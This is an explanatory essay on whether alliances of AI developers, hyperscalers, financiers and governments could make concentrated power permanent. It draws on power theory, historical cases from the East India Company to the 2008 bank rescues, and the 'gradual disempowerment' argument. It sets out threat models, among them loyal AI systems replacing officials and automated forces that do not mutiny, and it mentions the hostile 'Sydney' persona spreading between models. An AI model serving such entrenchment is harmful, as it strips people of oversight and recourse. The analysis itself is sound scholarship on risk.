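# Could AI firms allied with banks and governments entrench their power? The arguments and the evidence

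## What the claim is, and what would have to be true for it to hold

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), power concentration means that a shrinking group of people gains a growing share of the ability to decide what happens to others. One version of the worry concerns an alliance between the few companies that build the most capable AI models, the banks and investors that fund them, and the governments that buy from them and hope to gain from their success. Some researchers, campaigners and company heads argue that these groups could come to depend on one another so much that together they would control economic and political life in a way that nobody outside could reverse. This last condition, called entrenchment or sometimes "lock-in", is the most important part of the claim. Governments have favoured large companies many times before, but the fear is that this arrangement might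 be permanent.

The alliance can form without a plot, as each party pursues ordinary aims such as a return on a loan or a better weapon. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that he is uncomfortable with how much power is gathering in his industry, and that it happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

### The three parties

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Hyperscalers own computing capacity on the largest scale and rent it out. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a report on a possible collapse of the AI boom, lists five of them (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) and puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at roughly $700 billion. The two groups overlap, since Alphabet owns Google. They also depend on each other, because developers need data centres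 to train and run models, and hyperscalers need customers to fill those data centres. Both can offer allied governments software that writes code, sifts intelligence or finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and can offer allied lenders a claim on whatever income the technology eventually earns.

Financiers offer capital years before the income arrives. They include banks, bondholders, insurers and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies, outside banks and public bond markets), and sometimes the funder is a supplier. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, complained in November 2026 that one company was becoming the "de facto bank of AI", according to The Tribune's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*. She was referring to circular financing, in which a supplier funds its customer and the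 customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Ghosh added that this need not be fraud. It does make it harder to tell how much of the demand for AI is real.

Governments bring legal force to the alliance, which companies and lenders lack. They can tax, license, prosecute and wage war, and they can sign contracts large enough to keep a company in business. They can buy AI firms' software, approve their data centres and write copyright rules that favour them. They can offer financiers a backstop, a promise to bear the loss if a borrower cannot pay. In return, governments hope for tax revenue, growth and an edge over rival states. They are also the only party that could dismantle the alliance by law, so the claim depends in large part on whether they would remain willing and able to do so.

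### Power, and how one kind becomes another

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the capacity to make people do what they otherwise would not do, and he traces it to four sources. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and for shared norms and rituals. Churches and nationalist movements have both held it. Economic power comes from control over producing and distributing the things people live on. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, explains the other two. Military power is organised physical violence, and political power is the state's regulation of a territory through making rules and settling disputes. Although modern states command their own armies, Mann separates military from political power, partly because, as Domhoff reports, an army can overthrow the politicians it serves.

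In this theory, no source of power is more basic than the others, and each can turn into any other. Domhoff gives an example from medieval Europe. From about the twelfth century, merchants traded over longer distances and wanted protection from bandits and petty rulers, so they lent states the money to raise larger armies, which turned economic power into military power. In the arms race that followed, only states with large armies survived, and only states with the loyalty of lords and merchants could afford them. The survivors gained political power by extending their rules over wider territories. Capitalism spread more fully inside those borders, so the lenders gained too. States and merchants grew strong together because each needed what the other had. Neither conquered the other, but there was friction between them from the start.

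AI firms and their financiers hold economic power, and perhaps a little ideological power through systems that answer people's questions. They do not command armies or make laws. To rule anyone, they would have to convert the power they have into political or military power, most likely through a government, and each conversion could fail.

Mann distinguishes collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people hold over others. AI could greatly increase collective power, curing diseases and making most people richer, while distributive power shifted towards a few. Proof that AI benefits the public would therefore not refute the claim. Mann also separates commands from the diffuse pressure of markets and ideas, which people often feel as impersonal or even natural. A town that cannot run its hospital without one company's model depends on that company,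 even if nobody has given the town an order.

### Four conditions that pass for one another

In much of the public argument, people conflate market concentration, concentration of wealth, concentration of political power, and entrenchment. They often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

Market concentration means that a few firms make most of the sales or own most of the capacity. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares do not show that every leader earns a rent, meaning income above what competition would allow, and the case is less clear for the models themselves. Even von Thun, who directs the European arm of the antimonopoly Open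 Markets Institute, grants in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026) that people can switch between language models fairly easily. He worries about AI agents, programs that shop, make reservations and send email for a user, because an agent that knows someone's habits and works through their bank and calendar is much harder to leave.

Concentration of wealth is about who owns the assets and gets the income. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech at Yale in November 2026 that if a few AI firms dominated the market and took most of the returns, their owners and managers would grow much richer. He added that vigorous competition had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’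 In Labor Market* reports the figures he cited for the whole US economy. The richest 1 percent of households hold about a third of the nation's wealth, and the bottom half holds 2 percent. Labour's share of national income fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, from between 60 and 65 percent in the decades after the Second World War. But that decline began in 2001, about two decades before the current AI boom, and Barr conceded that part of it reflects problems of measurement. The figures show how unequally wealth and income are distributed, but they are so far weak evidence that AI is responsible, though labour's share fell especially steeply over the past year.

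Political concentration means that fewer people decide what the law is and what the state does. Money helps people gain that influence, but rulers have often had power over the wealthy. Domhoff gives the example of China, where he argues that trading networks were very important but never escaped the state's control. Evidence of political concentration has to come from decisions, such as a bill that failed after lobbying or a regulator that came to serve the firms it regulates (known as regulatory capture).

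Power is entrenched when it is hard to reverse, so knowing who holds power at one moment is not enough to show entrenchment. A group could hold enormous power this year and lose it in an election the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes having little influence today from having little chance of ever regaining it. The paper is about humanity as a whole, but the distinction also holds for people ruled by other people. Even if people depend on a ruling group and have not regained influence by a particular date, their loss may not be permanent. The claim therefore requires an explanation of why they would remain unable to regain influence. The starting point is also far from a monopoly on power. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue in the world, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6 percent of world output, according to *Extreme power concentration*,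 a problem profile by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours.

### The five steps

For the whole claim to hold, five things would have to be true:

1. A few firms control leading AI and the income from it.
2. Financiers have so much riding on those firms that their failure becomes intolerable.
3. Governments come to depend on the firms, or to own parts of them.
4. Work, votes, courts and information stop checking the alliance.
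5. Reversal becomes infeasible.

The useful evidence for the first step is market shares, prices, profit margins, and how long a leader stays ahead before a rival or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run) catches up. Heavy investment is weak evidence, since firms may be spending so much because none of them feels safe from competitors.

Evidence on step two can be found in loan contracts, bond prospectuses and the balance sheets of insurers and funds. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues that revenue from generative AI would have to grow by orders of magnitude within a few years to pay the industry's debts, and that poor disclosure and lending from outside the banking system make the risk hard to measure. Central bankers have begun to look at possible implications for financial stability, including Barr (2026)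 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*. Whether anyone would feel obliged to rescue investors depends on who holds the debt and whether their losses would spread to institutions the wider economy cannot do without, so the size of the debt alone would not settle the matter.

Step three can be traced through procurement contracts, loan guarantees and share registers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the big technology firms have tied their futures to a national strategy of dominance and public investment. Some in the industry have also tried to connect private debt to public money. According to the Open Markets Institute, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar floated a federal backstop for AI infrastructure in November 2025. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, explains why a company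 might want to look too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes. President Trump has often dropped partners who became a burden, but it is harder for him to drop a company whose failure could crash the stock market. Leicht calls the backstop episode "ill-fated", so it is evidence only that a firm wanted protection.

Step four is about bargaining power, meaning people's ability to make the powerful heed them by withholding work, taxes, votes or obedience. The relevant evidence includes employment and wage data, election results, court rulings against AI firms, and experiments on how well AI changes people's minds. Each kind of evidence covers only part of this power. Mass layoffs, for example, would weaken workers but leave them their votes, at least at first.

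There is hardly any direct evidence about step five, because it concerns a future that has not happened. Researchers can only draw on argument, historical analogy, economic models and expert judgement. Stead and Hobbs list mechanisms that might prevent a reversal. For example, a leader might use loyal AI systems in place of the officers and officials whose support he now needs, or a society might lose the ability to function without AI. Whether such mechanisms would work for long is among the most disputed questions in the subject.

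Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole. Suppose each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all five happening would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, but it shows how steps that are each likely can be unlikely to all happen. Some routes to entrenched power need fewer steps. A hyperscaler with enough cash might skip step two, and someone who seized a government with automated forces would have little need for bondholders. Doubts about AI debt therefore weaken the case that power will be entrenched through an alliance with finance, but leave the case for other routes largely unaffected.

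Steps one and two are also in tension, because a firm that collects a large, safe rent doesn't need a rescue. Von Thun mentions legitimate doubts about AI's financial viability and still fears monopoly. He can be right about both only if some sequence of events connects them, and anyone who argues for both steps needs to describe that sequence. Perhaps firms borrow heavily while the income is uncertain, a crash brings public support to the largest, their weaker rivals disappear, and the survivors then earn the rent.

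Existential-risk researchers such as those at 80,000 Hours stress steps four and five, while antimonopoly and financial-reform groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute work mostly on the first three. Some AI executives also make the claim. According to Fortune, Amodei emphasizes personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the outsize political influence that comes with them in a January 2026 essay.

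### Catastrophe, and serious harm short of it

Two outcomes would count as catastrophic. In the first, most people lose their political say permanently, or for so long that neither they nor their children regain it. In the second, people in power commit grave abuses that nobody can stop. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration is close to the first. It has three requirements: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that group severely disempowers a majority of people, and the new order sustains itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The second outcome is somewhat broader, because a mass atrocity that no court, army or neighbouring country can halt is a catastrophe even if the regime later falls.

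Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over the direction of their civilisation, so material comfort doesn't show that they still have it.

Serious but ordinary harm includes monopoly prices, a bailout at taxpayers' expense, lost jobs, a minister who sells a favour, and newspapers that close because they lose readers to AI agents. "Ordinary" here means that societies have met such harm before and still have tools against it. The harm can be enormous, and Stead and Hobbs note that repressive regimes and severe inequality already lead to death on a large scale. A crash that ruined AI's lenders and threw millions of people out of work might well do more damage in a year than a slow loss of political influence does in ten. It would still be ordinary harm as long as voters could remove the government that let it happen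 and a legislature could write new rules afterwards.

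## Earlier alliances of banks, industry and governments

Financiers, large companies and rulers have formed alliances many times. Some lasted for generations, but most of the famous ones ended. How reassuring that is depends on what ended them and whether it could happen again, so it helps to know first what held them together.

### How banks and industry grow into each other

The best-known theory comes from Rudolf Hilferding, an Austrian Marxist who later served as Germany's finance minister. Hilferding (1910) argues in *Finance Capital* that banks collect money from people who run no business and from companies with cash to spare. As industry grows, industrialists use far more capital than they own, and they can get the rest only through the banks. The banks owe interest on their deposits, so they have to invest the money. Less and less of it goes into trade and speculation, and the rest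 goes into industry. Hilferding calls bank money that has turned into industrial capital "finance capital". Its owners still regard it as money they can withdraw, although most of it has been spent on machinery and wages.

Banks in this position have a reason to end competition among their borrowers. A merger, or a cartel in which producers agree on prices or output, makes profits higher and steadier, so investors pay more for the shares. The bank that arranged the deal can keep much of the difference, and part of that gain can also be used to buy out owners who would rather not sell. Hilferding's example is the American Sugar Trust of 1887, which merged fifteen companies with a reported capital of $6.5 million and issued $50 million of shares. The trust raised the price of refined sugar, lowered the price of unrefined sugar, and paid a dividend of 10 percent, or $5 million a year on the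 original $6.5 million. Since a large cartel could dominate a small bank, the banks merged too, and bigger banks could finance bigger cartels.

Hilferding thought that this union changed what businessmen wanted from the state. They had opposed a strong government that handed out privileges while they were competing, but wanted one on their side once a few banks had brought them together. Tariffs protected the cartel's home market from foreign goods. Hilferding argued that a larger protected territory allowed larger plants and lower costs, so capitalists had an interest in expansion abroad, and this expansion set states against one another.

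Hilferding's theory fits Germany better than other countries, and may not fit Germany very well. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Universal Banks and German Industrialization*, argue that the German states did more than the banks to finance railways. They add that only joint-stock companies had the special relationship with banks, and that most industrial capital before 1914 belonged to other kinds of firm. Hilferding granted that English industry depended less on banks, because English savers bought company shares directly. Similarly, a hyperscaler that builds data centres out of its own profits does not have to obey a bank. A narrower part of the theory survives these objections, which is that lenders whose money is already invested in plant may prefer borrowers with protected profits to borrowers who compete hard with each other.

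### Why rulers keep their word to bankers

Bankers who lend to a ruler risk losing their property, because a government strong enough to protect it can also take it, and a dictator can tear up any law he has signed. *The Politics of Property Rights* (Haber, Razo and Maurer, 2003) explains how such a ruler can still make a promise that lenders believe. He protects the property of a few asset holders and leaves everyone else's insecure. He also keeps competitors out of their business, so that they earn rents, and some of those rents go to people who could hurt him, such as generals, governors or ministers. If he robs the bankers, he cuts off these people's income too, and they may turn on him. This arrangement, which the book calls vertical political integration, doesn't need an independent court because its members can punish one another.

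One example is Mexico under Porfirio Díaz, who dominated the country from 1876 until the revolution that began in 1910. Díaz let bankers write the rules on who could open a bank. The economy still grew fairly fast, a puzzle that Razo examines at length in *Social Foundations of Limited Dictatorship*. Bankers often lent to people they knew personally. Maurer argues that this practice sends capital to the wrong projects, but that without it, banks in a country with weak property rights would probably lend hardly anything to producers, which would be worse.

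The Mexican Revolution destroyed the old regime, and during the fighting rival governments forced loans from the banks and seized their reserves. The alliance between bankers and government returned after 1917, because the new governments needed credit to restore order and a working financial system to produce growth and taxes. *The Politics of Property Rights* recounts that Presidents Álvaro Obregón and Plutarco Calles therefore let the bankers write the laws on entry into banking again. Their governments also offered what Maurer, in *The Power and the Money*, calls a hostage, a government-owned commercial bank whose capital and profits would disappear if anyone changed the rules. Maurer concludes that the revolution, if anything, strengthened the ties between banks and politics. A government that owns shares in an AI firm gives a similar hostage, because it loses money when it acts against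 the firm.

The argument also extends to democracies. A bank needs a charter, which is the state's permission to operate. In *Fragile by Design* (2014), Calomiris and Haber trace the banking history of five countries to political bargains over charters. These bargains settle who may own a bank, who can borrow, and who pays when a bank fails. Wealthy people need a safe place for their cash and loans for their businesses, the executive needs buyers for the bonds that finance its wars, and the wider public wants to borrow cheaply. *The Lending Game*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, stresses that each group has an incentive to weaken the others. Calomiris and Haber argue that countries often keep credit scarce because scarcity serves whoever dominates their politics.

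The winning coalition can extend beyond a few rich men, as it did in the United States. In the early nineteenth century, farmers could not get loans from the few chartered banks, so they allied with small banks that had no branches. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, says in its summary of the book that the country had 27,349 banks by 1914. Banks without branches could not spread their risks and often failed. A broad coalition can therefore produce bad banking too, though it makes it hard for one group to control all the credit.

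The book's main finding is that politics shapes financial law. *Fatalistically Flawed*, a critical review from the Cato Institute, grants that many economists still need to be told this. The finding is useful here because it directs attention to who else belongs to the coalition and whether outsiders can force their way in, which are more informative than whether banks and governments are close.

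### What breaks the bargain

An alliance of banks, industry and governments lasts as long as each member can withhold something the others need. The people it harms are usually scattered, and each loses too little to make organising worthwhile. That leaves three common ways for the alliance to fail.

Such an alliance faces three main dangers. The first is a rival elite, meaning people with money or armed followers whom the alliance has shut out. Francisco Madero, who started the revolt against Díaz, came from one of the richest families in Mexico. The second is succession, because promises between individuals lapse when one of them dies or grows weak. In 1910 Díaz was eighty and had no agreed heir. Companies are less exposed to this danger than dictators, because a firm can replace its head without cancelling its contracts. The third is a fiscal crisis. A ruler who runs out of money can rob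 his bankers, as Mexico's warring governments did, or bring in new groups who will pay in return for a say in government.

### The English East India Company

The East India Company went further than any bank, because it became a government. Gautam Mukunda, in a 2026 article for Bloomberg, compares it with today's AI companies. Founded in 1600, the Company came to mint coins, run courts and collect taxes. Its army had about 260,000 men, roughly twice as many as Britain's, who swore loyalty to the Company rather than the Crown. In 1765 it won the right to tax Bengal, which turned a trading business into a self-financing state, since the taxes paid for soldiers who took more territory to tax. The Company raised those taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least one million people and possibly as many as ten million. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House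 of Commons owned its shares or took its money.

Mukunda describes the Company as answerable only to its shareholders, but this was true for less time than the comparison implies. In 1772 it nearly went bankrupt and asked the British government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in 1773 passed an act that began to regulate how it ruled. From 1784 a board of ministers supervised its political affairs. It lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped trading after 1833. In 1857 Indian soldiers in its army mutinied and set off a wider rebellion, and the next year the Crown took over its territory and troops.

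The East India Company's rule ended 93 years after it received the Bengal tax grant. A fiscal crisis gave Parliament an opportunity to intervene, and a mutiny later brought Company rule to an end. Indians then spent another 89 years under direct British rule, which shows that an alliance can fall without the people under it gaining power.

### The American money trust

Around 1910, an American company that wanted to sell more than $10 million of shares or bonds went through one of about six banks. J. P. Morgan & Co. was by far the most prominent (De Long, 1991, *Did J. P. Morgan's Men Add Value?*). Critics called the group the "money trust", and in 1912 a House of Representatives committee under Arsène Pujo began investigating it.

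The Pujo Committee's *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) counted interlocking directorships, the seats that men from the same few banks held on other companies' boards. Partners and directors of J.P. Morgan's firm, two allied banks and two trust companies that Morgan controlled held 341 directorships in 112 corporations, whose combined resources or capital totaled $22.245 billion. More than half of that sum belonged to 32 transport systems, mostly railways.

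The total is less precise than it looks. One seat on a large board does not give a bank control of the company. The total also counts some wealth twice, because it adds the assets of banks and insurers to the capital of railways and factories whose securities they held. The committee's narrower tally of 150 directorships in 110 corporations adds up the figures for three banks, so it counts a company more than once if it had directors from more than one of them.

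The committee had better evidence about how the banks avoided competing. When Morgan's firm won the right to sell a company's bonds, it offered part of the business to the others, and they did the same for Morgan. A bank that had sold a company's securities expected to keep the client, and witnesses defended this custom as professional ethics. Henry Davison, a Morgan partner, pointed out that bond issues had grown larger, which would explain why banks joined forces. But the committee found about 90 joint deals since 1907 for $5 million or less. Hundreds of smaller banks took part as underwriters, promising for a fee to buy any securities the public didn't want. The committee reported that they usually joined whether or not they liked a deal, because they feared the large banks would stop inviting them.

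The banks' influence also rested on other people's savings. In 1910 Morgan paid about $3 million for a majority of the shares in the Equitable Life Assurance Society. The shares earned him only roughly an eighth of 1 percent a year, but Equitable had $504 million of assets to invest. When the committee's lawyer pressed him on why he had bought them, Morgan said he had thought it was "the thing to do". A New York law of 1906, meant to separate insurers from banks, had given insurers five years to sell their bank shares, and the state later gave them five more. The shares that Equitable and another large insurer did sell ended up with Morgan's group and its associates, which helped the largest banking group to grow.

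The committee found no evidence from impartial sources that the bankers had used their power oppressively. Its search was limited because the national banks refused to open their books and the president declined to order an official to obtain the data. George Baker, who chaired the First National Bank, told the committee that concentration had "gone about far enough". He agreed that the safety of the system depended very much on the character of the men who ran it.

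Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who advised President Wilson and later sat on the Supreme Court, wrote in *Other People's Money* that these findings showed how "a few men control the business of America". He wanted to ban the conflicts of interest outright, because a banker who sat on a railway's board and also bought its bonds was on both sides of the sale. His deeper objection was political. De Long records that Brandeis told a Morgan partner that people feared the firm, and that this fear tended to paralyse business.

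### Did Morgan's directors do any good?

De Long tested a claim the bankers made in their own defence, that having them on a board made a company better. He compared the share prices in 1911 and 1912 of 20 companies that had a Morgan partner on the board with those of 62 others of similar size. Relative to book value (the shareholders' stake as recorded in the company's accounts), the Morgan companies' shares were priced about 30 percent higher.

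The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 such companies. De Long saw about a nine in ten chance that the true effect was positive, but only a two in three chance that it lay between 10 and 40 percent. A single failure, the shipping combine International Mercantile Marine, lowers the estimate considerably because its shares lost about a quarter of their value each year.

The source of the gain matters more for the argument than its exact size. When De Long adjusted for differences in earnings, the Morgan premium fell from about 30 percent to about 6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero in his data. Investors were paying mostly for higher profits and very little for Morgan's name. Those profits could have come from better managers, or from weaker competition when the same bankers sat on the boards of rival firms. De Long thinks both played a part. His test for monopoly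 profit found no sign of it, but he calls the test weak. He also found no sign that people who bought shares in Morgan's companies earned less than the market return.

He attributes the bank's long dominance to its reputation. Investors knew little about the companies they bought into, but trusted Morgan's firm because it had so much future business to lose if it cheated them. A new bank with few clients could not offer the same assurance, however honest it was. Morgan's firm could therefore charge high fees for decades without any law keeping rivals out. The industrial companies it created had no such protection, and US Steel, which Morgan organised, rapidly lost market share to Bethlehem Steel and other rivals.

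These results weaken the charge that the money trust simply looted the economy, but Brandeis could have accepted them all and still objected that a few men decided which businesses got money. De Long himself says that Morgan's 45 employees did something close to central planning, since they vetted top managers and chose which securities to sell.

Morgan died a month after the Pujo report came out, but his firm carried on. DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, lists the Clayton Antitrust Act's ban on interlocking directorships and the creation of the Federal Trade Commission among the results of the inquiry. Yet De Long dates the end of the system to the Great Depression. Many people blamed the slump on the stock market crash, so the bankers lost their political defenders, and in 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act separated investment banks from ordinary deposit banks. The inquiry and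 the first laws that followed it had therefore left much of the system in place for another twenty years.

### The zaibatsu

In Japan, the government's allies in banking and industry were family-owned businesses. During the 1880s the government sold mines and shipyards that it had built with public money, and merchant houses such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi bought some of the best. These houses grew into zaibatsu, groups of companies that a family controlled through a holding company. The largest groups had their own banks and trading companies, so a new venture could borrow the public's deposits and sell through the group's offices. They also funded politics, and Mitsui had close ties to one of the two main parties and Mitsubishi to the other. By the end of the Second World War the four largest groups held about a quarter of the paid-up capital of Japanese companies, much of it gained during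 the war.

American occupation officials saw the zaibatsu as partners in Japan's aggression. The groups did profit from rearmament, but it is doubtful how far they drove the policy. An ultranationalist murdered Dan Takuma, the head of Mitsui, in 1932. Army officers who had seized Manchuria distrusted the old business families, and in 1937 they chose a newer group, Nissan, to develop heavy industry there. By then the soldiers seem to have directed the businessmen more often than the other way round. The profits a firm makes from a policy therefore don't show that it shaped the policy.

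The alliance lasted about sixty years and ended with Japan's defeat in the Second World War. The occupation authorities dissolved the holding companies and took the families' shares, and the families never regained their position. The authorities also considered breaking up 325 operating companies, but split fewer than twenty because the US government had decided it wanted a strong Japan as an ally. The large banks survived, and in the 1950s many former zaibatsu firms gathered around them again, with looser ties than before. De Long, writing in 1991, counted Japan among the countries that had apparently kept many institutions of this sort throughout the century.

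### The banks rescued in 2008

American banks in 2008 had a different kind of power, which came from the damage their failure would do. Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, and lenders stopped trusting one another. Congress then authorised $700 billion for a rescue, and the Treasury used part of it to buy shares in banks. Stronger banks had already begun to absorb weaker ones with official encouragement. JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch. The rescue did not prevent a deep recession, and American unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009.

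Some observers feared that finance had become too large for any government to discipline. The Baseline Scenario's *What Is Finance, Really?* (2009) pointed out that financial services made up no more than 1 or 2 percent of the economy in the nineteenth century, and that Morgan never employed more than 100 people. Earlier presidents had confronted a powerful but small industry, whereas by 2009 finance was a large part of the economy and its troubles threatened everyone else.

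The worst of that fear did not come true. Banks repaid the Treasury's investment, the government sold its bank shares after a few years, and the banks could not stop Congress from passing the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, which brought stricter rules for large banks. But the biggest banks had grown through the crisis, and they still exist. The 2008 crisis supports the part of the claim about AI in which a crash brings public money to the largest firms while weaker rivals disappear. It gives much less support to the idea that a rescued industry goes on to rule. Banking crises are also common. According to *Fragile by Design*, the Hoover Institution's summary of a seminar by Calomiris and Haber, most countries have had at least one since 1970, and few people would say that most countries have lost their self-government to banks.

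| | East India Company | Money trust | Zaibatsu | Banks in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Territory, taxes and an army | Access to capital for large companies | Banks, mines, industry and trade | Deposits, payments and credit |
| Main instrument | Tax rights and soldiers | Board seats and joint bond sales | Family holding companies | Threat of a general collapse |
| Main harm | Famine and conquest | High fees, less competition, fear | Concentrated wealth; a disputed role in war | Recession and public risk |
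| What ended it | Debt, regulation, then mutiny | Depression and legislation | Defeat and occupation | New rules, but no break-up |
| After how long | 93 years from the tax grant | About 40 years | About 60 years | Still in being |

### What four cases can and cannot establish

These four cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. Writers remember the East India Company and the money trust because they were unusually powerful and because their ends make good stories. Few books are written about alliances that did little harm or dissolved quietly. The four cases also differ in kind. One was a company that governed, one a circle of bankers, one a set of family groups, and one an industry in an emergency. Calomiris and Haber's method is better in this respect because they follow five countries over several centuries, including periods when the bargain with banks was narrow and periods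 when it was broad.

Even three clear endings are weak evidence about the risk that such an alliance could be permanent. If each alliance had a 30 percent chance of lasting forever, all three would still end about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Historians also could never observe that an alliance is permanent, only that it has not ended yet.

The most useful evidence in these histories is how each alliance ended. The main causes were war, economic crisis and legislation, often in combination. None of the alliances ended quickly, and one that lasts sixty years takes up most of a person's life, even if later generations can call it temporary. In India and Japan, the end came only after enormous numbers of people had died.

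### Which exits would remain if machines did the work and the fighting

Of the ways an entrenched alliance can lose power, mutiny is the one that automation threatens most directly. The East India Company could rule only while Indian soldiers obeyed it, and in 1857 many of them rebelled. Mukunda observes that no AI company has a quarter of a million troops, but adds that the use of drones in Ukraine suggests it may not need them. Machines could still fail, or an enemy could take control of them, but they would not refuse orders as soldiers might when told to act against their own families, unless someone had built them to refuse.

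The power of fiscal crises to force changes in these alliances would fade more slowly. Parliament gained some control over the East India Company because the Company needed a loan, and Mexican governments rebuilt their banks because they needed taxes. A coalition that earned most of its income from its own machines would depend less on other people's money, somewhat as rentier states live on oil and need little from their taxpayers. AI firms are far from that position while they rely on outside lenders. If that reliance is going to shrink, a government that wants conditions in return for support has most to gain by setting them early.

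Legislation ended the money trust peacefully. This required voters who could change a government, members of Congress who wanted to act, and officials who would enforce the laws. If work were automated, people would still have their votes but could no longer back them up by striking, and automated officials would enforce whatever their controllers told them to. Laws passed before then could decide who those controllers are.

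Foreign powers could still defeat such an alliance as long as several states had forces of comparable strength. But foreign defeat is a terrible thing to rely on, and it would not help if the alliance had spread to all the strong states. Company heads, lenders and generals would still quarrel over the proceeds, and rulers would still grow old. With automated forces, however, a few people might settle their quarrels without the rest of the population. Rival elites have usually had to seek popular support, sometimes by granting rights.

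Mexico's revolutionaries defeated the old regime but went back to the bankers in the 1920s because they could not govern without credit. A government that broke up an alliance of AI firms and financiers would face a similar problem, because it would probably still want the software, the tax revenue and the military advantage, and would need someone to supply them.

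## The arguments that AI could make concentrated power permanent

The East India Company needed Indian soldiers to rule, and the zaibatsu needed workers to run their mines and shipyards. Writers who think AI could make concentrated power permanent start from this kind of dependence. They argue that if machines did the fighting, the work and the paperwork, the people who do these jobs now would lose the leverage that comes from being able to refuse.

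The researchers and one company head who have developed this idea disagree about who would end up in charge and whether anyone would have to intend that outcome. But nearly all of them assume that AI will become able to do most paid work, including soldiering and administration. Their arguments are therefore not independent evidence, because a mistake about automation would weaken most of them at once.

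### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without a coup or a rebellion by machines. They make six claims, which in outline are:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
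3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the rest.
6. If people lose enough influence in this way, they can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

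Firms make what people will buy with their wages. Consumer spending is around 70 percent of American output. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share has been about 60 percent for over a century, although the series Barr cited has fallen well below that. If wages shrank towards nothing, firms would sell mainly to whoever still had money, which might be other firms running AI. A company that kept people checking every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Expectations would speed up the shift from workers to AI, since students who think a profession will vanish don't train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate.

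People might grow richer while their share of decisions falls, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In their absolute disempowerment scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until ordinary households can't afford necessities.

Their account of culture draws on evolutionary theory. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about it online, their posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as they concede, and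 people did most of the spreading.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and obey the law without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights. South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their workers to compete, and became democracies after about two generations. A government that taxed AI firms and policed with machines would need much less from its citizens.

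The obvious remedy is to tax the AI firms and share out the money. But the paper's fifth claim implies that this would give officials power over people who once paid for the state and now lived on payments from it, just when the state needed them least. This is a good objection to monthly payments that a government can stop, but a weaker one to giving people shares in AI firms outright, since a government would have to confiscate those.

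The argument depends most on its third claim, which has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues explain well how being needed gives people influence, but that influence might outlast the need, because laws, property and habits persist for a while. They say the effect of human participation is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen its absence. For the same reason, nobody has evidence of how fast people's influence would fade without it.

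The paper's argument also supports the claim about an alliance only in part. It gives a reason to expect step four, in which work, votes and information stop acting as checks on power. But in the paper's more pessimistic passages, company heads and ministers lose control along with all other humans.

### How quickly people could become unnecessary

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the assumption about automation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between what a model can do in tests, the products firms build with it, and the slow process by which organisations change how they work. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes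 are dangerous, and expect many people to move into supervising it.

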